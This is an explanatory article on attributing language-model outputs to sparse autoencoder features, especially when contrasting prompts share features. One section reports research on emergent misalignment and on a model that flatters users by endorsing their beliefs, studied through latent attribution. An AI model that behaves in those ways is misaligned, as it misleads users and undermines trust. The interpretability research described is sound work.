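# Sparse autoencoder features as a basis for attribution when contrasting inputs share the same features

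## What are sparse autoencoder features, and how is a model's output attributed to them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger model as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from thousands or millions. Each unit of the SAE, together with its direction, is a feature, and many features have a recognisable meaning, such as French text, Polish surnames or plural subjects. Feature-level attribution scores each feature that is active on a given text for its contribution to a chosen output of the model. Researchers use these scores to explain single predictions, to trace computations through a model and to find the features behind unwanted behaviour.

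When two inputs call for different outputs but activate the same features, a list of those features alone cannot explain why a model would respond to them differently. For example, a list with one feature for cats, one for dogs and one for chasing fits both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as largely a series of additions to these vectors. In each layer, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Each adds its output to the token's vector. This running sum is called the token's residual stream, and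 any intermediate vector in the model is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

Much interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In the additive model that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use for their survey of the field, an activation is

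$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of concept $i$ on the current input and $w_i$ is its direction. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must therefore let some directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The overlap causes interference: a readout along one direction also picks up other concepts that are present and point partly the same way.

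Interference stays tolerable because most concepts are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts stored in a single dimension. As the concepts become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. Superposition would also explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things, and it is why researchers look for more directions than there are dimensions.

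### The sparse autoencoder

The standard SAE has two parts, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$ and produces the feature code $z$, which holds one non-negative number per feature, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$ by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each scaled by its feature's activation. Column $i$, written $d_i$ below, is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and the columns together form the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors, because the encoder vector determines when the feature activates and the decoder vector determines what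 it adds to the residual stream.

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes the SAE to use few features but also shrinks the activations of those that remain. Gao and colleagues avoided this shrinkage with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest encoder scores and sets the rest to zero. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. A third common design, JumpReLU, gives every feature its own threshold.

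In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active depends on the scores of all the other features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that the public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, keep the 16 highest-scoring of 32,768 features at each token. The feature ranked seventeenth gets an activation of zero, however close its score was to the cutoff. A feature's absence from the code is therefore weak evidence that the model's activation lacks the corresponding concept.

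No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the full decomposition as

$$x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, which held 1 to 15% of the variance in their SAEs. A modest error can still matter a good deal to the model. When Gao and colleagues substituted their SAE's reconstructions for GPT-4's own activations, prediction quality fell to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The size of a dictionary is also a choice of the researcher and no count of the model's concepts, and two training runs on the same model can produce different dictionaries.

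A transcoder has nearly the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the output of a model component, usually an MLP, from that component's input. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation rather than describing a state of the model, as an SAE does.

### From a feature to a score

Attribution explains a single number, called the metric. Marks and colleagues used contrast pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the property under study. To study grammatical number, they used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and their metric was the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Many researchers use the difference between two logits instead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it partly because it can reveal components that work against the correct answer. Most effects add up in logits, whereas probability exaggerates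 effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out.

In the running example, suppose each sentence is followed by "The animals running away are the", and let the metric $m$ be the logit of "dogs" minus the logit of "cats". If the model interprets each sentence correctly, $m$ is positive for "cats chase dogs" and negative for "dogs chase cats".

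Now take the activation $x$ at one token and treat everything the model does afterwards as a function $m(x)$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ at $x$, the vector of rates at which $m$ changes as each coordinate of $x$ changes. Removing feature $i$ turns $x$ into $x - z_i d_i$. If $m$ is roughly linear over that step, then

$$m(x) - m(x - z_i d_i) \;\approx\; z_i\,(d_i \cdot g) \;=\; A_i.$$

The left side is how much the feature was adding to the metric. The right side is the basic attribution score, which is the feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the gradient. If a feature for dogs has activation 4 and $d_i \cdot g = 0.5$, its score is +2, so removing it should lower $m$ by about 2. A feature for cats with activation 3 and $d_i \cdot g = -0.5$ scores −1.5, so removing it should raise $m$. An inactive feature scores zero even if the output is very sensitive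 to its direction, and so does a strongly active feature whose direction is perpendicular to the gradient.

Applying the same gradient to the decomposition above gives $g \cdot x = \sum_i A_i + g\cdot b + g\cdot\varepsilon$. The reconstruction error has its own score, $g\cdot\varepsilon$, so Marks and colleagues keep it in their analysis as an extra node beside the features.

With a contrast pair, the reference point can be the other prompt instead of zero. The score becomes

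$$A_i^{\text{pair}} = (z_i^{\text{clean}} - z_i^{\text{corrupt}})\,(d_i \cdot g),$$

where "clean" marks the prompt under study and "corrupt" its counterpart. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses this form, summed over the token positions that matter for the task and averaged over prompts.

### Checking the score by intervention

Attribution scores are estimates, which researchers can check by intervening on the model as it runs. Zero ablation subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the residual stream and recomputes the later layers. Mean ablation sets the feature to its average activation, and steering adds a chosen multiple of $d_i$.

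Activation patching uses both inputs of a contrast pair. In the running example, a researcher would run the model on "cats chase dogs" (the clean run) and store its activations, run it on "dogs chase cats" (the corrupted run), and then repeat the corrupted run with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart. If $m$ rises from negative towards positive, the stored activation carried information about which animal runs away. *How to use and interpret activation patching* distinguishes this test from the reverse one. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can give different results.

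Each exact patch requires a separate run of the model, which is too slow for a dictionary of millions of features. Attribution patching instead approximates each patch's effect linearly, as the gradient times the difference in activation. *Attribution Patching: Activation Patching At Industrial Scale* introduced the method, which uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate every patch between two prompts.

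The accuracy of the gradient estimate depends mainly on how much the feature's activation is changed. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared gradient scores with real interventions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Among single-feature ablations that changed the output at all, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases. Linear probes, fitted to how a feature's activation varies with the output across prompts, were correct in 17 to 35%. An observational method also ranked features poorly in one example, where Gemma-2-9B continued "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature it ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Gradient scores from one backward pass closely predicted both results.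 However, when Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's maximum observed activation, the linear estimate broke down for most features.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of these errors to the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, that is, to the curvature of the metric along the patch. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components were responsible for 80% of the error. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways the method misses important components. For SAE features, Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate except in the earliest parts of the network, where it was too low. They switched to integrated gradients, which sum gradients taken at several points between the two activations (ten, in their case) and require more computation.

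They used those scores to find the features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 nodes, counting both features and error terms, accounted for most of the model's performance. When they applied the same procedure to neurons, about 1,500 were needed to account for half.

### Attribution graphs

A score on the output leaves open what made the feature active. An attribution graph answers this for one prompt by applying the same arithmetic between features. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that an earlier transcoder feature $i$ contributes

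$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to a later feature $j$ at the same token, where $e_j$ is the encoder vector of the later feature. This is the basic score with an encoder vector in place of the gradient. The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, while the dot product depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every prompt.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic turned this into a general procedure. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs of an 18-layer model with it preserved the most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular prediction, so for each prompt they add back the reconstruction error and hold the attention patterns and normalisation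 factors at their original values. The corrected replacement reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The weight of an edge is the activation of its source times the total weight of the linear paths from source to target. The full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then label the remaining features, group similar ones and perturb them in the original model to see whether the predicted changes occur.

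Edges can be positive or negative. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found that basketball-related features had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, open-source software for building attribution graphs. It can also build a graph from the difference between two logits, which suits contrastive questions.

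A graph holds the list of active features fixed, which limits its use for predicting interventions. Li zeroed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers, and the set of features selected at the second layer changed in 74 to 89% of cases. Adding the predicted changes to all the encoder scores and selecting the features again cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121 on one Pythia-70M pair (predicting no change would score 1). On subject–verb agreement, however, these more accurate activations gave worse predictions of the model's output, because the features that entered or left the list implied a larger change than the model itself made.

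### Three meanings of direction and relation

The claim that features miss "directional" or "relational" information can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily relevant to the others.

Relation type is which relation a text expresses. "Cats chase dogs" and "cats feed dogs" differ in relation type and in nothing else. Role assignment, which the literature also calls binding, is which entity fills which place in the relation, and here "cats chase dogs" differs from "dogs chase cats". Role assignment is not the same as word order: "dogs are chased by cats" begins with dogs, but the cats still do the chasing. Direction of effect belongs to a feature and an output, and it is the sign of the feature's influence: whether the feature pushes the metric up or down. (A feature's decoder direction is a different thing again, a vector in activation space.)

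For example, a single feature for chasing could be active on both sentences and correctly identify the relation type without encoding who chases whom. A positive attribution score would indicate that the feature contributes towards the answer "dogs", but still not who chases whom. Comparisons need extra care because they can express the same fact in two ways. "B is larger than A" reverses the roles in "A is larger than B". "A is smaller than B" states the same reversed fact, but keeps the original order of the names and changes the relation type.

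### Contrastive attribution at OpenAI

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) applied contrastive attribution to unwanted behaviour in language models. The paper calls features latents. It built on *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026), which studied how training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly. That study compared a model before and after the harmful training, picked the latents whose activations had changed most, and steered with them to see which affected behaviour. However, a large change in a latent's activation may not affect behaviour, and the method requires two closely related models.

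The newer method needs one model and pairs of completions to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without it. The first case study used 35 pairs sampled from a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

The score estimates how much the model's loss on a completion would rise if a latent's direction were reset to its average level. (The loss is low when the model finds the completion probable.) At prompt token $t$, for latent $i$, it is

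$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at a middle layer, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. This is the basic score with two changes. The baseline is the mean instead of zero, and the formula skips the encoder, using the projection of the whole activation onto $d_i$ in place of the latent's own activation. A latent that is zero in the feature code can therefore still receive a score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the value for the acceptable completion from the value for the unwanted one, averaged over pairs and kept the 100 latents with the largest difference.

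In the first case study, the tokens most closely aligned with the top latents included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". To test whether each latent causally influenced behaviour, the researchers steered the misaligned model away from it and a separate, well-behaved model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the results. Compared with the 100 latents chosen by difference in activation, more of these latents could shift behaviour in both case studies, and their average shift was larger. The same latent ranked first in both case studies. Steering with it produced provocative, aggressive text, and it was the strongest latent for inducing either problem, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

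The steering results are good evidence that the ranking finds latents that can influence the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that those latents produced the sampled completions, because steering only shows what effect a latent can have. Comparing the activation and attribution rankings also does not isolate the benefit of attribution, because they differ in more than the formula. The activation ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared completions from one model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the attribution estimate is poor where the gradient changes a lot between the actual activation and the average.

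One property of this design bears directly on shared features. A language model computes its activations on the prompt before any of the completion exists, so $a_t$ is identical for the two completions in a pair. Subtracting the scores leaves

$$\delta_{i,t}^{C} - \delta_{i,t}^{C'} = -\big((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big),$$

with $C$ the unwanted completion and $C'$ the acceptable one. The entire difference comes from the gradients. Attribution can thus separate two outputs even when every feature has exactly the same activation on both sides, because it measures which output each feature favours. With "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the inputs themselves differ, and an explanation has to find where the model registers that difference.

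## What can attribution say when two contrasting prompts activate the same features?

The equation that splits an activation into features and reconstruction error also splits the difference between two activations. Let $x$ be the activation at one token and layer on "cats chase dogs", let $x'$ be its counterpart on "dogs chase cats", and let $\Delta$ stand for the value on "cats chase dogs" minus the value on "dogs chase cats". Subtracting one decomposition from the other gives

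$$\Delta x = \sum_i \Delta z_i\, d_i + \Delta\varepsilon.$$

The constant $b$ is the same on both prompts, so it cancels. The equation is exact for every SAE because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the features leave out. If the two activations differ, then the feature activations, the reconstruction errors, or both must differ.

### From activations to outputs

Later layers also read the activations at other tokens, which are the context $c$ for the activation under study. The metric is therefore a function $m(x,c)$, and its difference between the prompts has two parts:

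$$m(x,c)-m(x',c') = \big[m(x,c)-m(x',c)\big] + \big[m(x',c)-m(x',c')\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of patching this one activation while the context stays fixed. The second is the effect of everything that reaches the output by another route. If $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to $x$ on "cats chase dogs", then to first order

$$m(x,c)-m(x',c) \;\approx\; \sum_i \Delta z_i\,(d_i\cdot g) \;+\; g\cdot\Delta\varepsilon.$$

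Each term in the sum is the contrastive score of one feature, except the last, which is the contrastive score of the error. A TopK encoder jumps when a feature crosses the cutoff, but this does not matter here because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the encoder affects only the size of the edit, and the gradient of the model's output stays the same.

The approximation is exact if $m$ is affine (linear plus a constant) along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. Otherwise the leading error has size $\tfrac12|\Delta x^{\top}H\Delta x|$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* divides this quantity by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. When the score is near 1, curvature could change the attribution's size or even its sign. Most of the curvature comes from downstream layers, so a researcher cannot estimate it from the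 patched component alone. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

Another check is to compute the score twice, once with the gradient from the original input and once with the gradient from the corrupted input, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does for models that take images and text. For an affine metric, the two scores differ only in sign. For a quadratic metric, they differ in size, but averaging the two gradients gives the exact answer.

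Integrated gradients extend this idea to any smooth metric. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient along the line from $x'$ to $x$, then $\sum_i \Delta z_i(d_i\cdot\bar g) + \bar g\cdot\Delta\varepsilon$ equals the patching effect exactly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this property among the axioms of attribution as completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference in output. Exact patches of single features do not have this property. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* defines a component's effect with every other component held at its original value, and if two components interact, their effects measured this way do not add up to their joint effect.

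Many analyses report the feature terms and drop the error term, which is risky because the two can be large and opposite. In Li's single-feature ablations, the features that entered or left the list at the next layer implied a change typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the model's own change in activation, and the change in reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Li also predicted feature activations two layers on, scaling the error so that 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. Passing the change through both layers in the model's own activation space gave an error of 0.053. Rewriting it as features halfway, which discards the change in reconstruction error, gave 0.884. Li intervened on single features rather than comparing contrast pairs, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

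### The same features at different strengths

In the simplest case, two prompts activate the same features at different strengths. Suppose that only two features are active at the final token, one for dogs and one for cats, and that the animal being chased has the higher activation. With the dogs feature listed first, the codes are (1.0, 0.6) for "cats chase dogs" and (0.6, 1.0) for "dogs chase cats". The metric is again the logit of "dogs" minus the logit of "cats", and its gradients along the dogs and cats decoder directions are 2 and −2. For simplicity, assume that the metric is linear and the error is zero.

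| | Dogs activation | Dogs score | Cats activation | Cats score | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cats chase dogs" | 1.0 | +2.0 | 0.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| "dogs chase cats" | 0.6 | +1.2 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Difference | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

The two feature sets are identical, with a Jaccard overlap of 1, yet the model gives opposite answers. Adding the sign of each feature's effect would not distinguish the prompts, because the dogs feature pushes towards "dogs" and the cats feature pushes towards "cats" on both. If a researcher kept only the set and gave each feature its average activation of 0.8, the predicted metric would be 0 for both prompts.

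The contrastive scores avoid this problem. They divide the difference of 1.6 equally between the two features, and the error term is zero. The feature code contains the information, but the researcher discards it by turning the code into a set of active features. Some networks do encode order by magnitude, so this loss can matter in practice.

The overlap between two prompts' lists of highly attributed features depends partly on how long the researcher makes the lists, so the choice of cutoff can hide or reveal the same difference in attribution. For example, the feature with the highest absolute score is dogs for one prompt and cats for the other, so lists of one feature have an overlap of 0. Lists of the top two features have an overlap of 1.

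Small differences in activation can matter too. A feature that differs by only 0.05 between the prompts contributes 1.0 to the metric if the gradient along its direction is 20. Someone looking only at activations could easily dismiss such a feature as shared background.

### Identical feature codes

Now suppose that every feature has exactly the same activation on both prompts. All the $\Delta z_i$ are zero, the two reconstructions are identical, and the equation for the difference in activations reduces to

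$$\Delta x = \Delta\varepsilon.$$

If two prompts produce the same feature code at a site, no function of that code can separate them. This includes any probe or classifier trained on the code, and any description that a person or a language model writes from the active features and their strengths. Any difference between the model's activations at the site is entirely in the reconstruction error. If the activations there are identical, the difference is elsewhere in the model.

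Even a small error can produce the whole difference between the prompts. Suppose both sentences have the code (0.8, 0.8) and the gradients are still 2 and −2, so the features contribute 1.6 − 1.6 = 0 on each prompt. Let $u$ be a unit vector perpendicular to both decoder directions, and let the error be $+0.1u$ on "cats chase dogs" and $-0.1u$ on "dogs chase cats". If the gradient along $u$ is 8, the error contributes +0.8 to the metric on the first prompt and −0.8 on the second. The outputs match the table above, but the error now accounts for the entire difference of 1.6.

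If the two decoder directions are also perpendicular and of length 1, the squared length is 1.28 for the reconstruction and 0.01 for the error. The SAE therefore misses less than 1% of the activation by squared length, and it would look excellent by the usual measure of reconstruction.

Standard SAE training does not prevent this, because its loss depends on the size of a missing component and not on that component's effect on the output. Suppose an SAE has the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ and a spare feature pointing along $u$. Activating the feature at strength $z$ on "cats chase dogs" would make this part of the loss $(0.1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 0.1-\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2 or more, the loss is lowest with the feature off, even though the gradient of 8 makes $u$ matter so much to the model.

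A TopK SAE can also give two different activations the same code. The code stays the same if the difference between them is at right angles to the encoder vectors of the active features and is too small to push another feature past the cutoff. The TopK SAEs that Li studied keep 16 or 32 features at each token, while the activations have hundreds of dimensions, so an activation can move in hundreds of independent directions without changing its code. The encoder scores of the other features may well change, but the selection step sets them to zero, so the difference doesn't appear in the code.

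Real contrast pairs will rarely have identical codes, but patching can show how large $\sum_i\Delta z_i(d_i\cdot g)$ is compared with $g\cdot\Delta\varepsilon$. In the numerical example, copying the two feature activations from one run to the other changes nothing because the values are already equal, whereas copying the error reverses the answer. An analysis that keeps the error as a node, as Marks and colleagues do, attributes the entire difference to that node. An analysis that omits the error gives every feature a contrastive score of zero and leaves the difference unexplained.

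An error node has no meaning attached to it, so a high score there shows where the missing information is, but not what it is. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error nodes from their circuits severely disrupted subject–verb agreement, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The errors therefore matter to the model, but the experiment doesn't show whether they contain anything about relations.

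### The same code in a different context

Identical codes do not guarantee identical attribution scores, because a score also depends on the gradient, and the gradient depends on the rest of the prompt. If feature $i$ has the same activation $z_i$ on both prompts, its basic scores differ by

$$A_i - A_i' = z_i\, d_i\cdot(g-g').$$

The OpenAI method at the end of the previous section relies on the same effect, but its two gradients come from two completions of one prompt rather than from two contexts, as they do here.

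For example, suppose a feature for chasing has activation $z = 1$ on both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and the errors at its token are also equal. At another token, the model represents a quantity $s$, which is +1 when the cats do the chasing and −1 when the dogs do. A later layer multiplies the two, so the output $m = zs$ is +1 on the first sentence and −1 on the second. The gradient of $m$ with respect to $z$ is $s$, so the chasing feature's basic score is also +1 on the first sentence and −1 on the second.

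The contrastive score of the same feature is zero because its activation has not changed. The quantity $s$ gets a score of $2\times 1 = 2$, which is the whole difference in output. The basic score estimates the effect of removing the feature, which would take the output from +1 to 0 on one prompt and from −1 to 0 on the other. The contrastive score estimates how much of the difference in output between the prompts is due to a change in that feature, so the two methods do not conflict.

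Sarpong and Commey show how the choice of reference point changes attribution, using a similar function, $f = x_1x_2$, at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients split the credit equally between the two variables when the reference is (0, 0), but give all of it to $x_2$ when the reference is (1, 0), although the function and the prediction are the same. The second result follows from the missingness axiom, under which a variable that equals its reference value receives no credit. When the reference is the other prompt, a feature with equal activation on both prompts must therefore get zero credit, even if the model could not produce either answer without it.

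Scores that differ between contexts show that the model uses the same feature differently on the two prompts, which the feature code does not show. The scores do not identify the cause. In the example, a researcher would have to examine the other token to find $s$. Attribution graphs have the same ambiguity. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their values on each prompt, so two graphs can contain the same features but connect them with different weights.

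Averaging across prompts can hide even this evidence. In a dataset with equal numbers of the two sentences, the chasing feature would have an average score of zero despite affecting the output on every prompt. Guo and colleagues provide evidence that gradients vary considerably among similar prompts. They split the average effect of an ablation into a term based on the mean activation and mean gradient and a term based on the covariance between activation and gradient across prompts. The covariance term was larger for a substantial share of the selected features, even though they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length.

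### Codes added up over tokens

So far the comparison has been at a single token. Researchers often want one list of features for the whole prompt, so they sum or average over tokens. This can remove a difference that the feature codes contain.

Suppose each word has one feature, which is active only at that word. On "cats chase dogs" the cats feature is active at the first token and the dogs feature at the third, and on "dogs chase cats" the two swap places. The codes differ at those two tokens, but summing over tokens gives the same result for both prompts, with 1 for cats, 1 for chase and 1 for dogs. The set of features active anywhere in the prompt is also the same.

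*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of sentences to explain the binding problem. If a network represented a sentence as the plain sum of one vector per concept, the two sentences would have the same representation, because addition ignores order. So would 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. This argument concerns what a network could store in a single vector, but a researcher who adds up feature codes also loses the order, even if the network itself keeps the words apart. The sum can distinguish the two sentences only if the dictionary has separate features for, say, cats as subject and cats as object.

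The result depends on whether the researcher sums across tokens before or after multiplying by the gradient. Suppose the gradient along the cats direction is +1 at the first token and −1 at the third, with the opposite signs for dogs. The metric is then +2 on "cats chase dogs" and −2 on "dogs chase cats". Summing activations first gives a difference of zero for every feature, and no later step can recover the 4 units of output difference. Computing contrastive scores at each token and then summing them gives 2 to cats and 2 to dogs. This total is correct, but the sums don't show which token each contribution came from.

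For prompts built from a template, in which matching tokens play matching roles, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two tokens as two separate nodes. For other text, where tokens don't match up this way, they multiply to get the feature's effect at each token, sum these effects over tokens, and then average over examples.

Looking only at the final token has the opposite problem. Guo and colleagues compared gradient scores with a linear probe that reads a feature only at that token. In 29 to 37% of all cases on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect although the gradient score was not negligible. Nearly all the features in these cases were never active at the final token. Two prompts that share a feature code at the final token can still have different codes at earlier tokens.

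A difference at an earlier token may also mean little. The code at the first token of "cats chase dogs" will differ from the code at the first token of "dogs chase cats" because the words differ, which distinguishes the prompts only by word order. To show that features encode role assignment, a researcher needs a difference that follows the roles when the word order changes, as in the passive.

### Averages over many contrast pairs

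The split into features and error also applies to averages. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, derive it for pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". They construct a contrastive direction by subtracting the activation on the affirmative sentence from the activation on the negated one and averaging over 150 pairs. A second direction uses the SAE: it takes the average difference in each feature's activation, multiplies it by the feature's decoder direction and adds up the results. With a bar for the average over pairs, the two are related by

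$$\sum_i \overline{\Delta z_i}\; d_i \;=\; \overline{\Delta x} \;-\; \overline{\Delta\varepsilon}.$$

Averaging and rearranging the equation from the start of this section shows that the SAE direction equals the raw contrastive direction minus the average difference in reconstruction error. If the feature codes match within every pair, the SAE direction is zero and the raw direction equals the average difference in reconstruction error. A researcher could then steer the model with the raw direction but not with the SAE direction.

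In their experiments on steering translations, Nguyen and colleagues keep only the $K$ features whose activation rises most under negation, so their SAE direction also lacks the contribution of the other features, including those that become less active. With $K=1$, the same rule would keep the dogs feature in the table above (a difference of +0.4) and drop the cats feature (−0.4), so the resulting direction would account for only half of the difference in output.

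The relative length of the two directions is a poor measure of how much of the contrast's effect the dictionary captures. In two of the Gemma 3 models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one coordinate held 84 to 93% of the squared length of the contrastive direction, but setting it to zero made almost no difference to steering. Comparing the dot product of each term with the gradient would be more relevant.

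Averaging also works better for negation than it would for role assignment. In a negation pair, one sentence is always the negated one, so the differences point in a similar direction. Neither "cats chase dogs" nor "dogs chase cats" is marked in this way. If a researcher drew pairs of animals at random and subtracted "B chases A" from "A chases B", every ordering would be as likely as its reverse, so the average difference would tend to zero. This would happen in both the raw activations and the feature codes, even if the model clearly distinguished the two sentences in each pair.

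### What follows from a shared feature set

If two prompts share a feature set at one token, it strictly follows only that the presence or absence of those features at that token cannot explain why the outputs differ. The features may still differ in strength, the reconstruction errors may differ, or the difference may come from another token. Sharing a list of highly attributed features also proves little. In the example with $m = zs$, the chasing feature scores +1 on one prompt and −1 on the other, so it would have the same rank by absolute value on both.

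A language model computes its output from the residual streams of all the tokens at any given layer, so if these were identical on two prompts, the outputs would be identical too. When the outputs differ, then, at every layer at least one token must have a different activation. After the last layer, only the final token's residual stream affects the next-token prediction, so the difference must be in that vector. A representation gap can therefore exist in the model's activation at one token, or in the feature codes across a whole layer, but not in the model's activations across a whole layer.

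If two prompts lead to different outputs but a residual-stream SAE assigns them the same codes at every token of some layer, the reconstruction errors at that layer must contain the difference. If only the set of active features is the same at every token, the difference must be in the feature strengths, the errors or both. Neither conclusion applies when the model gives the same output for both prompts, since it may have failed to tell them apart.

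Two prompts with matching codes in one SAE may also have different codes in another. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyses cases in which two SAEs decompose the same activations, each with its own directions, active features and errors. When Li trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points, only 20% of the decoder directions in one SAE could be fitted by a single direction in another, and the rest needed a combination of several. A difference between the prompts that falls into one SAE's error might therefore appear in another's features.

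A change in the feature set also doesn't show that the features encode the relation, because two prompts can activate different features for reasons unrelated to who is chasing whom. In the public TopK SAEs that Li tested, reducing one feature's activation by 10% changed which features were active at the next layer in 19 to 25% of cases. Even a tiny change can push a feature over the cutoff, and its activation then jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value.

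## How much do feature sets overlap across contrasting prompts?

The cat and dog examples used invented feature codes in which both prompts activated the same features. The overlap between real prompts depends on what differs between them, on the layer, and on how researchers choose the features to compare. A literature search found no study that reports the same top-attributed SAE features for both prompts in a contrast pair and infers a representation gap from the match. One experiment on film reviews comes close, and several others measure how changing the entity, wording, language or topic affects the feature set.

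### A feature shared by positive and negative reviews

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs that explain a linear probe's score instead of an output logit. A linear probe is a direction in activation space, fit so that an activation's dot product with it indicates some concept. Their sentiment probe for Gemma-2-2B classified 80% of held-out film reviews correctly at layer 21. They used a cross-layer transcoder to trace which features contributed to the probe's score on each of 100 prompts.

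The most informative feature appeared in 87 of the 100 graphs and had nearly the same activation on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues concluded that it responds to the evaluative language of film reviews and does not indicate whether the review is favourable. However, its meaning is uncertain because it also appears in their graphs for toxic language, where they describe it as responding to expletives and slurs.

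Palit and colleagues also tried to predict the probe's score from a list of which features were present on each prompt. For sentiment, the list explained at most 23% of the variance in the score, and only 8% at layer 21. The same procedure did much better on toxic language, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.86, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the poor sentiment result. They inferred that the sentiment probe reads "a continuous geometric direction in the full residual stream" that a discrete list of features cannot recover.

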